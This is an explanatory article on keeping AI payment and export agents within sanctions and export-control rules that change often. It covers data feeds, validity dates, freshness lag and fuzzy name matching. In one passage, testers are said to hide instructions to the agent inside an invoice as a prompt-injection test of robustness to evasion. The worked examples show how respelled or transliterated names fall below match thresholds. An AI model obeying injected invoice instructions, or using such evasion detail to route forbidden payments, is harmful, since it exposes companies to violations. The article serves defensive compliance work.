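# Keeping AI agents within sanctions lists, export controls and other rules that change often

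## Agents bound by rules that other bodies keep changing

An AI agent is a learned model, usually a large language model, that takes actions by calling software tools. Companies now let agents pay bills, order goods and handle new customers. Governments and other outside bodies set many of the rules for this work and change them often, sometimes without notice. The company running the agent has to make sure it follows each change in time, and may have to prove years later that it did.

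A payment to a supplier can become illegal after a manager approves it but before an AI agent sends it. In October 2026 the card network Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, launched a live pilot in which agents start and complete payments of invoices that the buyer has approved. The agents work through the suppliers' own payment portals (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026), and no human authenticates the payment, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). A similar agent at a US company could have had an invoice from a Dubai trader due on 10 September 2026, which a manager had approved the week before. That day the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, added a batch of people to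 its main sanctions list, several of them with Dubai addresses (OFAC, *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast*, 2026). If the trader were among them, the payment would now be generally illegal, even though the invoice, the bank account and the manager's approval were the same as the day before. The agent could not learn this from the invoice or from its training.

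Declining to pay may not be enough either. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that a US company must freeze any property of such a person that it holds. The company must put frozen money in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States and report it within 10 business days. If the trader had left a deposit with the company, an agent that refunded it would break the rule, as would one that paid the invoice.

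### Tool calls and the permitted set

A tool call is a structured request from the agent to a program, such as "pay this account this amount". The model only produces the request, and the program moves the money. Tool calls are convenient for stating rules because each call has definite content and happens at a definite time.

Let A be the set of all tool calls the agent could make. Let t be the time, and let s be the facts that bear on the case: who the payee is, who owns the payee, what the goods are, where they are going, which licences the company holds. The rules in force at t, applied to s, leave some of A permitted. Call that part C(t, s). A hard constraint is the requirement that

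a ∈ C(t, s) for every action a taken at time t,

whatever benefit an action outside the set would bring. In the Dubai case s stayed the same, t moved from 9 to 10 September, and "pay the trader" dropped out of C. A change in s can have the same effect with no change in the rules, for instance if a person already under sanctions buys the supplier.

Rule changes also make some forbidden transactions legal. OFAC removes numerous entries from its main list each year, and it issues licences that permit what a sanction would otherwise forbid. On 15 October 2026, it published new designations together with new and amended licences, including one for certain transactions with Lukoil petrol stations outside Russia (OFAC, *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation; Issuance of New and Amended General Licenses*, 2026). An agent that kept to the strictest rules it had ever held would therefore refuse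 business that has become legal.

A hard constraint rules out an action whatever its benefit, whereas other goals can outweigh a preference learned in training. Suppose developers train an agent to maximise r(a) − λv(a), where r(a) is the benefit of an action, v(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight on rule-breaking. With λ = 100, a forbidden payment worth 120 to the company scores 20 and refusing scores 0, so the agent pays. A larger λ raises the benefit needed to outweigh the penalty, but a large enough benefit still outweighs it. Training also doesn't guarantee behaviour, so even an agent trained with an enormous λ may misjudge a case unlike those it trained on. And v encodes the rules as they stood when the developers wrote it. Under a hard constraint, the agent maximises r(a) only over the permitted actions, C(t, s), so the forbidden payment is not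 an option. Trade-offs work well for goals such as speed or politeness, but sanctions law does not allow a breach in return for a large enough benefit.

Every system works from a copy of the rules and whatever information it has about the facts, without direct access to C(t, s). A forbidden payment can go out because the copy is out of date, because the system has misidentified the payee, or because the agent breaks a rule that the system has recorded correctly.

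### Where the rules come from

A rule source is a body or publication outside the agent's operator that sets and changes the rules. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden parties, where anyone not on the list is allowed. OFAC's principal list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), holds thousands of names, and its entries can include aliases, birth dates and passport numbers that help tell people apart. OFAC updates it frequently. Besides the September and October releases, OFAC published another batch on 23 November in *Iran-related Designations* (2026). Other agencies keep their own lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List and the State Department's list of debarred parties. In its guidance on name matches, OFAC refers questions about a match on those lists to the agency concerned.

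Sanctions lists differ in what they forbid. US persons generally may not deal at all with anyone on the SDN List, while some of OFAC's other lists forbid only particular dealings, such as trading a company's public securities. A company can also be blocked without appearing on any list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, unless the relevant legal authority provides otherwise. For example, the rule covers a company if one blocked person owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

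Written regulations with conditions and exceptions are harder to encode. Some sanctions cover a whole country or region, or one sector of its economy, and whether a transaction is allowed depends on its purpose as well as on who takes part. A general licence permits a type of transaction for anyone who meets its conditions, without an application, while a specific licence permits particular transactions for the persons it names. Some activity is exempt altogether. Similarly, whether an export needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. In the release of 10 September, OFAC also announced that, "effective immediately", it would presume denial of applications for specific licences concerning Iran, except where the law requires otherwise or in certain circumstances such as risk to life. No list entry records this change in wording, so a system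 that loads only the list would not contain it.

A licensing registry is an official record of who is currently permitted to do something. Unlike with a sanctions list, having no entry means having no permission. For example, where only licensed wholesalers may sell medicines, a pharmacy's ordering agent needs to find an active entry for the wholesaler at the time of the order, because a licence that was valid last month may since have expired or been suspended.

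If a download fails and leaves an empty file, a careless check against a list of forbidden parties lets everybody through, while a careless check against a registry of permitted parties refuses everybody. Old data are dangerous in both cases, because an old list lacks the newest additions and an old registry still contains permissions that the authority has withdrawn.

### Liability without knowledge

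Civil liability under US sanctions law is strict. OFAC warns that in many cases a US person may be liable without knowing, or having reason to know, that the transaction was forbidden. The duty to comply falls on people and organisations, so the company is responsible for the payment to the trader in Dubai, and its agent's use of yesterday's list is no defence to the violation itself. In criminal cases, by contrast, the government typically has to establish a wilful or knowing violation, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*.

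Most OFAC programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the maximum civil penalty under that act at $377,700 per violation. The alternative maximum is twice the value of the transaction, according to the Treasury Department's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty*, which concerns a separate outbound investment programme that uses the same penalty authority. The dollar amount would normally have risen in 2026, but the Office of Management and Budget's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* cancelled that year's adjustment because a government shutdown had left the office without the necessary inflation data.

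Few violations will cost that much. OFAC weighs, among other things, whether the company knew of the conduct, how good its compliance programme was, and how soon the violation occurred after sanctions were imposed. A company that reports its own violation may see the base penalty halved. A well-built system therefore reduces what a company pays for a mistaken payment, but the payment is still unlawful.

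Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an agent complies. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service, in which a search had paired a user with a similar entry on a watchlist. Each pairing is an alert, a possible match that a person or program must confirm or clear. Only 156 of the alerts were true matches. A program that cleared every alert would be right 98.7 percent of the time but would miss every true match.

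The most relevant measure is the miss rate, the share of truly restricted parties or actions that the system lets through. For that program it is 100 percent. A much better system that misses 5 percent of the 156 and makes no other mistakes would let through about eight people and still be more than 99.9 percent accurate. If each miss were a payment forbidden under IEEPA, the eight would be separate violations with a combined maximum penalty of about $3 million, and the thousands of correct decisions would not cancel any of them. Misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because an outdated list produces the same error on every payment to the same party, and people under sanctions have good reason to look for whatever gets through.

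Refusing everyone produces a low miss rate, so a low miss rate means little unless the rate of false refusals is reported with it. Many potential matches are false, as OFAC notes, and someone whose funds a bank freezes by mistake has to apply for a licence to get them back. OFAC recommends a compliance programme suited to the risks of the business and does not require a particular error rate. The legal constraint is strict, but every practical way of meeting it involves some judgement about which errors to work on reducing.

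### Four designs

The designs keep the rule in different places when the agent acts, so they require different steps on 10 September to stop the payment to Dubai.

- Retrieval means looking up current rule text and placing it in the model's input when a case arises. The payment stops if the new entry is in the searchable collection, the search finds it, and the model then acts on what it has read.
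- Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it behaves as the rules require. The model needs no lookup at the moment of decision. When a rule changes, someone has to prepare new examples and train again.
- A hard-coded filter is a rule written into program code or configuration that blocks matching actions. It refuses the payment once a person or an update script has put the trader's details into it, however strongly the model favours paying.
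- Tool-based checking relies on a screening tool, a service that answers from current data whether a party or action is restricted. The payment stops once the service has the new entry, provided that something makes the check compulsory, such as a gate, a program between the agent and its tools that can refuse a call.

Real systems combine these approaches. The agent that He and colleagues built for TikTok Pay retrieves guidance from a store of dated rules and past cases, and asks human compliance staff questions when it rates its own confidence below high.

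### Freshness, robustness to evasion, auditability

Freshness is how quickly a rule change reaches the agent's actions. It is measured by the freshness lag, the time between a rule taking legal effect and the agent following it. An agent that makes 200 payments an hour with a lag of six hours makes 1,200 payments under the old rules. An operator can record the lag for each change, for example over the last hundred changes, and should report the longest lag as well as the median, because one long lag is enough for a violation. The operator should count lags after a relaxation separately, because they cause wrongful refusals instead of forbidden payments.

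Robustness to evasion is how well the system blocks restricted parties and actions when someone is deliberately trying to get them through. Testers can measure it by disguising restricted parties and actions and counting the share that the system misses. They might respell a name, add a new company as an intermediary, or hide instructions to the agent in an invoice (a prompt injection). This miss rate is meaningful only when reported with the number of attempts the testers had, what they knew about the system, and how many legitimate payments it refused under the same settings.

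Auditability is whether an outsider can establish afterwards why the system allowed or refused an action. A company can measure it by giving a reviewer only the records of a random sample of past decisions and counting the share for which the reviewer can identify the rules in force and the facts used, and reach the same decision. The sample should include old cases, because OFAC requires full and accurate records of each transaction subject to its regulations to be kept for 10 years. Failure to keep them carries a separate penalty, with a maximum of $73,011 in 2025. Over those 10 years the list will change many times, and the company will probably replace the model that made the decision.

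## Collecting the rules and recording when each is in force

Seven steps take a rule from its publisher into the company's own copy, whichever of the four designs the company uses:

1. Find the authoritative feed, meaning the publication with legal force or the closest thing to it that a program can read.
2. Fetch it on a schedule, and again whenever the publisher announces a change.
3. Verify that the file is complete, genuine and current.
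4. Parse it into records with named fields, such as name, alias and date of birth.
5. Compare the records with the last version and list what is new, altered or gone.
6. Approve the differences, through automatic checks or through a person.
7. Put the new version into use and keep the old one.

To stop the payment to Dubai on 10 September, the company would have had to finish all seven between OFAC's release and the agent's next payment run.

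### The US, UK and EU lists

OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* offers the SDN List as one download and OFAC's other sanctions lists combined as another. A company that loads only the SDN List will miss the parties with whom US persons may do only some kinds of business. The service also offers delta files, containing only the changes, and an interface that lets programs pull the data directly. The formats on OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* page include PDF for people, and XML, CSV and fixed-width text for programs. The XML comes in three versions, each with its own schema, a formal description of the fields in a file.

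OFAC does not update the SDN List on a fixed schedule (OFAC, 2002). Its *Recent Actions* page shows releases on 18, 20, 21 and 24 August 2026. The 21 August release consisted of general licences and a related FAQ answer, so a program that watched only the list would have missed it. OFAC also revises its guidance. Several answers about blocking and reporting in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) are dated 26 October. One explains that a bank must reject, rather than freeze, a transfer to a non-blocked person in Iran, and report the rejection. An agent that handles payments needs to know this distinction, which the list files don't contain.

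The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) publishes the UK list in seven formats at fixed web addresses, with a schema and email alerts. The update log on FCDO's *The UK Sanctions List* (2020) page records 80 changes to the list between 28 January and 12 November 2026, almost two a week. About a third added names, 14 removed at least one, and most of the rest altered existing entries. The largest single addition was 297 designations. Eleven entities under Russia-related investment restrictions are on a separate list, which a company also has to load.

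EU sanctions are harder to collect because two bodies share the work. The Council of the EU adopts sanctions as legal acts, which bind from the day they appear in the Official Journal. For example, a regulation of 23 October 2025 added names to the EU's main Russia list and entered into force on its publication date (Council of the EU (2025)). The European Commission then copies the asset freezes into its Financial Sanctions Files (FSF), which most screening systems load. According to the Commission's *FSF Stakeholders' User Manual*, the files come as XML, CSV and PDF, with notifications by email and RSS.

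*EU sanctions data* (2024), by the data provider OpenSanctions, puts the usual copying delay at a day or two, rising to a week for large packages and three weeks for one published around Christmas. OpenSanctions sells a faster alternative, so it has a reason to stress the delay, but the European Commission also warns, in its description of the *Consolidated List Of Persons, Groups And Entities Subject To EU Financial Sanctions*, that updates trail the Journal and that only the Journal is authentic. Yet EU law requires providers of instant payments to check their customers against new sanctions immediately.

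The files are also incomplete. They cover only asset freezes, as OpenSanctions' *EU sanctions from the Official Journal* explains, and leave out ships banned from EU ports, companies under export controls, and companies under sectoral financial restrictions. They can also list people before the Journal does. The Commission uses a temporary code for people whom the UN Security Council has just listed but the EU has not yet added to its own law, according to OpenSanctions' *[EU-UNLI] New EU listings of designations by the United Nations (UN)*. The files can therefore include a name that no EU legal act covers yet and omit a company that it is already illegal to pay.

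For the EU, the authoritative source is the Official Journal, which is written in legal prose. OpenSanctions checks the EU's document repository every 15 minutes. An automated tool drafts entries from each amending act, and people check the draft against the published text, so new names typically reach the OpenSanctions dataset within hours. A company can pay a provider for this work or do it itself, and should also load the Commission's files.

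### Four dates for every rule

A rule's validity period is the time during which it is legally in force. The rule may be published before or after that period begins, and the company may receive it later still, so each record needs four dates. The table shows them for OFAC's General License 131A, which permitted negotiations to buy Lukoil's international business. The last line is an invented example, and the rest comes from the notice OFAC (2026) published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

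| Field | General License 131A |
| --- | --- |
| Published | 10 December 2025, on OFAC's website |
| In force from | 10 December 2025 |
| In force until | 12:01 a.m. Eastern time, 17 January 2026; OFAC replaced it early, on 14 January |
| Received by us | 10 December 2025, 4:40 p.m. Eastern time |

The Federal Register printed the licence on 2 March 2026, 44 days after the expiry date in its text. A company that collected rules only from the Register would have learned of the permission after it had ended. The two middle dates determine whether an action was lawful. The company can use the first and last to measure its own delay and to show a reviewer what it could have known at the time.

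When OFAC replaced the licence on 14 January, the "in force until" date changed. The company should add a new version of the record, showing when it was received, and keep the old version unchanged. Otherwise nobody could later tell what the system had on file on 12 January.

OFAC has renewed this licence many times. In August 2026 it replaced version H, which was about to expire, with version I, which ran only until 19 September (Global Sanctions, *US renews Lukoil International general licence until 19 September 2026*, 2026). By 21 October the licence had reached version K (Mr. Sanctions blog, *October 21, 2026*, 2026). Despite these renewals, the system should treat the permission as ending on each expiry date unless OFAC has issued a new version.

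The time of day when a rule expires matters too. OFAC's *General License GG* (2026), dated 21 October, lets companies wind down their business with Karnakis and Karnakis "through 12:01 a.m. eastern standard time, November 20, 2026". A database that stores only the date and treats the licence as valid until the end of that day would permit these transactions for almost a day too long. In an earlier licence for Lukoil petrol stations, OFAC gave the expiry as "12:01 eastern standard time" without specifying a.m. or p.m. A parser should stop at an ambiguous time like this and refer it to a person.

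Some permissions end with no date set in advance. On 24 August 2026 the State Department revoked the terrorist designation of the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, and OFAC took the group off the SDN List. OFAC also revoked a general licence that existed because of the group's role in the Syrian government, as it was no longer necessary, according to the announcement in Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026). On the same day, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended five Iran licences indefinitely and gave companies until 8 September to wind down the activities those licences had permitted. Three of the five are sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, including one for personal remittances to Iran. An agent that searches an older copy of the Code will find these permissions with no sign that they have been suspended.

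### The Affiliates Rule: in print but not in force

A restriction can also be published but not in force. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published the Affiliates Rule. The rule extends the controls on certain listed entities to their affiliates, so it can cover companies that are not on any list themselves. BIS has since suspended it twice, the second time in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

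| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the rule |
| 10 November 2025 | A one-year stay takes effect |
| 12 November 2025 | BIS publishes the stay |
| 5 November 2026 | BIS files an extension of the stay for public inspection |
| 9 November 2026 | The extension takes effect, on the day the first stay was set to end |
| 10 January 2027 | The extended stay ends |

In early December 2026 the rule is therefore published but not in force. A system that stores only the publication date would apply it and refuse lawful exports. A system that deleted the rule when BIS stayed it would have nothing to apply in January. The record has to allow several validity periods for the same rule. This rule has one that ended on 10 November 2025 and another that begins when the stay runs out, unless BIS extends the stay again.

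A program could easily misread the extension notice. BIS gives the original rule's publication date correctly in one place and wrongly, as 20 September 2025, in another. Both mentions have the same Federal Register citation, 90 FR 47201, so a loader that identifies rules by citation would detect the mismatch, but one that takes the first plausible date might store the wrong one. BIS also suspends the rule "through" 10 January in the summary but "until" 10 January in the operative paragraph. Under the first wording the rule returns on 11 January, and under the second it could return a day earlier. A cautious operator would apply the rule from the start of 10 January and accept that some refusals that day may be unnecessary. The notice omits the date the rule first took effect, so the loader has to get it from the original rule.

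BIS filed the extension only four days before the first stay was due to end. An operator should prepare for the rule to return in January or the stay to continue, and should check for a new notice every day as the date approaches. Chinese rules may change at about the same time. On 9 November, China's Ministry of Commerce extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months to carry out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

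### The November 2026 chip rule

The next BIS rule came into force much faster. BIS (2026) announced new controls on advanced computing chips on 15 November 2026, and they took effect on publication four days later, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, though certain recipients with US headquarters are excluded. They also need one for any destination if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An agent still using the rules from 18 November could have booked a shipment of the chips to Malaysia on the 19th without the required licence.

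One document can need several records. The rule takes effect on 19 November, but shipments already on their way get a conditional 30-day grace period, which ends on 19 December if it runs from the effective date. Data centres that already serve the affected customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If a loader stores only the effective date for the whole rule, the record will be wrong for both groups.

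BIS used the same rule to rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips issued in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts remained valid. Four dates can't show that an agency has chosen not to enforce a rule it hasn't yet rescinded, so the record also needs a note, and a lawyer has to decide what the agent should do in the meantime.

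### How many payments get through

The freshness lag is the sum of several delays:

lag = publisher's delay + wait for the next refresh + processing + approval + rollout

The publisher's delay is the time between a rule taking legal effect and a usable file existing. Processing covers verifying, parsing and comparing.

Suppose an agent makes r payments a day to a supplier, and a government adds the supplier to a sanctions list. If the company refreshes its copy of the list every T days, and the listing is equally likely to fall at any point between refreshes, the agent makes r × T/2 forbidden payments on average before the next refresh, assuming the other stages take no time. At two payments a day, that is 2 × (1/24)/2, or about 0.04, with hourly refreshes and 1 with daily refreshes. If the rule is stored in the model's weights and the developers retrain every 90 days, it is 90. Each number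 doubles in the worst case, when the listing comes just after an update.

A publisher's delay of d days adds r × d payments, however often the company refreshes:

| Refresh | No publisher's delay | 2-day delay | 21-day delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every hour | 0.04 | 4.04 | 42.04 |
| Every day | 1 | 5 | 43 |
| Every 90 days | 90 | 94 | 132 |

The 21-day column shows the longest delay that OpenSanctions reports for the Commission's files, and the 2-day column shows an ordinary one. If the publisher updates its file immediately, switching from daily to hourly refresh prevents nearly all the expected violations, and refreshing even more often prevents very few more. With a 21-day delay, the same switch prevents one violating payment in 43, and collecting from the Journal would help the company far more.

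Data suppliers can also add delays. OpenSanctions says on its page for the *UK FCDO Sanctions List* dataset that it is scheduled to check every two hours, but it provides updated bulk files only once a day, so a customer that downloads the bulk file every hour still gets new data once a day.

Approval is the stage companies are most likely to forget. If a person has to sign off each change and a listing arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agent can make about five more payments to the supplier before the reviewer starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday. Some review is still needed because a bad file can also do damage, but additions and removals carry different risks.

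It makes sense to apply additions to a sanctions list automatically but have a person check removals before they take effect. A mistaken removal lets forbidden payments through, which is worse than holding up a lawful payment until someone corrects a mistaken addition.

### Failed downloads, changed formats and removals

When a fetch fails completely, the system should keep the last good version, raise an alarm and record how old its copy is. Whoever designs the check on each action should decide how old a copy may get before the agent has to stop. Partial failures are harder to notice. The Commission supplies each file with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, which recipients can recompute to detect damage. An archived 2020 copy of OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals List* page shows that OFAC has done the same.

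A checksum can't show that a file is out of date. Until January 2026 the UK had two sanctions lists, and many firms screened against the one from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). The government closed that list at 9 a.m. on 28 January but left it online for reference, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*. The old search tool still works, with a warning from OFSI that it covers only designations made up to that day. A program that kept downloading the old file would get a valid list every time but miss every later addition, including the 297 in a single update. The best protection is to check that the file contains the new names mentioned in the publisher's log or email alerts.

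The same change retired the "OFSI Group ID", so people whom the UK has listed since 28 January have only a "Unique ID". Software that uses the old number as its key might reject the new entries, or store them all under one blank key so that each overwrites the last. The official instructions for converting the data also need checking. In the FCDO's *Format guide for the UK Sanctions List*, the table that matches new fields to old ones swaps passport numbers and national identification numbers, apparently by mistake. A company that followed the table would compare a supplier's passport number with other people's national identification numbers.

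File formats can disappear as well. The FCDO has twice logged that it "restored" formats of the list, once including the XML version. All seven formats hold the same data, so a company can fetch two and compare the number of entries. OpenSanctions' parsers for the EU's consolidated legal texts raise an error at any label or date format they don't recognise, rather than skipping it or assuming a meaning. This causes more interruptions, but a parser that skips what it doesn't recognise may drop a sanctioned company without anyone noticing.

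A file that has lost half its entries since yesterday is probably broken, so it is useful to limit how much a list can change in one update. But a large change can be genuine. The FCDO once made 3,814 variations in a single update, across all 28 of the UK's autonomous and mixed sanctions regimes. A system that holds back an unusual update for review should still use the new names in it.

An entry can disappear from a sanctions list because the party was delisted, because a duplicate entry was resolved, or because the download was incomplete. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and entities from the SDN List, including dead people and defunct companies, and resolved 18 sets of duplicate entries, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). A program that treats every missing identifier as a delisting would have cleared some parties that were still listed under another number. Before the agent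 resumes payments to a party, the company should find the removal in the publisher's announcement, such as OFAC's *Russia-related Designations Removals; Counter Narcotics Designation Removal* (2026), and search the new file for the party's other names and identifiers.

Removals can also arrive late. After an EU delisting act, OpenSanctions keeps the name in its Journal dataset until the EU publishes a new consolidated text. In the meantime, its customers may refuse someone the law no longer restricts.

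### When countries disagree

A company that operates in several countries may have to follow the rules of each. In the notation used earlier, if US, UK and EU law all apply to a transaction, the permitted set is what the three have in common:

C(t, s) = C_US(t, s) ∩ C_UK(t, s) ∩ C_EU(t, s)

An agent subject to several countries' rules must refuse anyone who is on any of their lists of forbidden parties. Where it needs permission, every country's licence must be in force, so the earliest expiry governs. In November 2025 the US licensed dealings with Lukoil's Bulgarian businesses until 29 April 2026, while the UK extended its own licence only to 14 February, according to a post on the personal blog benborges.xyz (2025). A company under both legal systems could rely on the US licence after 14 February only if the UK renewed its own.

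Each record should therefore name the country that made the rule, and the system should never merge entries for the same party into a single "allowed" or "forbidden", because a US delisting could then erase a UK restriction that still applies. The facts s must also include whose law governs the transaction, which can depend on the company, its staff, the bank and the currency. Applying every country's rules to every payment is simpler, but it blocks some business that is lawful where it takes place.

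Limiting the agent to actions that every country permits works as long as each country only forbids things, because the agent can always comply by not acting. It fails if one country requires an action that another prohibits, such as when one country's court orders the company to return a deposit that another country's law requires it to freeze. There may then be no permitted action left, and the system should pass the case to a lawyer with both rules and their dates.

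## Deciding whether a party is covered by a list

A company with an up-to-date sanctions list still has to work out whether a payee is on it. Screening systems do this in two steps. First, a program compares the payee's name with every name on the list and raises an alert for each one that is similar enough. Then a person or another program compares other details, such as birth dates, and clears or confirms each alert. The first step has to flag even loose matches, because the second can't catch a listed person who raised no alert. As a result, most alerts are false, including about 99 in 100 in the TikTok Pay data.

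In February 2023, a man under UK sanctions opened an account at Bank of Scotland with a passport that spelled his name differently from the sanctions list, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). The surname had one changed letter, the forename had one changed letter and one extra letter, and the middle name was missing. The bank's sanctions screening raised no alert.

The next day, a separate check for politically exposed persons (people with prominent public roles) flagged him because its commercial list included the passport spelling. Nobody reviewed the alert for 13 days, and the account stayed open. The reviewer then discovered that he had been under sanctions but concluded that both the UK and the EU had delisted him, when only the EU had. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it four days later. OFSI fined the bank £160,000, having halved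 the penalty because the bank reported the breach itself.

### Scoring a transliterated name

Many screening programs measure how similar two names are by counting edits. RapidFuzz, an open-source library for comparing text, counts the single-character insertions and deletions that turn one string into the other. If that number is d and the strings have m and n characters, the score out of 100 is

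score = 100 × (1 − d / (m + n))

Suppose a list has an entry for the invented name Abd al-Rahman Mansur, and a customer's Turkish passport spells the same name Abdurrahman Mansur. The program puts both names in lower case and replaces the hyphen with a space, so the forenames become "abd al rahman" (13 characters) and "abdurrahman" (11). Turning the first into the second takes four deletions (an "a", an "l" and two spaces) and two insertions (a "u" and an "r"). So d is 6, and the forenames score 100 × (1 − 6/24) = 75.

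The shared surname raises the score. The token-set method in RapidFuzz, which compares names word by word, gives 100 × (1 − 6/38) = 84.2, because the full names have 20 and 18 characters and differ by six edits. If the program raises alerts at 85 or above, it won't flag this customer.

Small changes would reverse the result. With the surname Mansuri, one letter longer, the score is exactly 85 and the program raises an alert. If the program deletes the hyphen without replacing it with a space, the original pair scores 86.5. A developer who alters how the program handles punctuation can therefore affect which sanctioned people it finds, without changing the list or the threshold.

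The token-set method gives a score of 100 if every word of one name appears in the other. This helps when a customer leaves out a middle name, but it also means that a payee recorded only as "Mansur" matches every Mansur on the list. Ignoring missing words doesn't help much if the remaining words are misspelled. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, identifies the Bank of Scotland customer as Dmitry Ovsyannikov, also spelled Ovsiannikov. With the letter changes that OFSI describes, his forename and surname would score about 86 by this method. A ten-letter middle name in only one of the records would lower that to about 67. The bank may have used a different method, but any method that compares letters needs some rule for missing words.

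### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the match threshold helps find more listed parties but also produces more false alerts. Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, using company names and addresses from OFAC's lists and thresholds from 80 to 95. At higher thresholds, a larger share of the alerts from letter-based methods was correct, but these methods found far fewer of the true matches.

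Two pairs from their test data show why no threshold works well for every name. "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellat Ins. Co." are the same company, but score only 70 on the token-set method once the program removes the full stops. "NPC International" and "NVC International" are different companies, but score 94. Any threshold low enough to catch the first pair also flags the second. Expanding common abbreviations before comparing names fixes the Mellat case, and Allen and Hatfield made 17 such replacements for company names. They warn that this is less reliable for names transliterated from languages such as Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

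Regulators leave the choice of match threshold to the company. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one for its own search tool and told users to set it based on their own assessment of the risks. Copying a threshold from another program is unsafe because programs calculate scores differently. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* uses Jaro-Winkler, which gives extra weight to matching letters at the start of a name, and Soundex, which compares how names sound, so a score of 85 there has a different meaning from 85 in RapidFuzz. The tool uses fuzzy logic only in the name field and looks for matching characters in the others, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021).

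### Name embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers, and this can work for names even when they share few letters or use different alphabets. A program compares two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions move apart. The program raises an alert if the value reaches a threshold, as it does with letter scores.

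In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, measured how much embeddings add. Huyut took 7,103 entries for people from the UK and EU lists, which covered 5,296 individuals because many were on both. Huyut then generated 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names were written in one of six ways, with 200 customers for each way. The other 11,000 were not on the lists, but some closely resembled a listed person.

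The program raised an alert for every entry with a token-set score of at least 85, up to five per customer. A second version also used embeddings, with a threshold of 0.79. Huyut had chosen that threshold in a pilot to average no more than one extra alert per ten ordinary customers. The table shows the share of listed people for whom each version raised an alert on the right entry.

| How the customer's name was written | Letters only | Letters and embeddings |
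| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

A company that tested its screening only with exact names would conclude that the screening was perfect. When it compared only letters, the program missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, 62 of whom had Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Embeddings closed more than half of the gap for Cyrillic names, whose entries often include the original script, but only about a sixth of it for Arabic-origin names.

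Adding known spellings to the company's copy of the list may help more. If the entry for Abd al-Rahman Mansur also listed "Abdurrahman Mansur", the Turkish passport would score 100. After the Bank of Scotland case, OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advised firms to ask whether their screening can handle spelling and transliteration variants, and to consider commercial lists if their risk justifies the cost. Bank of Scotland already had the right spelling in the list it used for politically exposed persons, but didn't use it for sanctions screening.

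### OFAC's steps for assessing a match

On 9 September 2026, the day before the designations in the Dubai example, OFAC revised its advice on what to do with an alert. It now recommends six steps:

1. Find out which list the alert comes from, since screening tools often include lists from other agencies and from software vendors.
2. Check whether the alert concerns a name on an OFAC list. If it concerns a country, a government or an unlisted company with blocked owners, consider passing it to a supervisor or the compliance department before acting.
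3. For a name, compare the complete list entry with everything known about the party, and ask the party for documents if necessary. If the company can reasonably determine that the match is not valid, it may go ahead.
4. If several details match and nothing rules the party out, follow the company's procedure for likely matches. Once the match is confirmed, check whether a licence or exemption covers the transaction.
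5. If neither does, work out whether the law requires the company to block the property or reject the transaction.
6. Report any blocking or rejection to OFAC, and keep records of how the company assessed the match and what information it used.

For step 3, OFAC suggests comparing birth dates, identification numbers, nationalities and addresses. It warns that an address alone may not indicate a match, since many businesses can share one. If the listed person is well known, photographs can help. OFAC also marks some aliases as weak, and a company may leave these out of its screening if it judges the risk acceptable.

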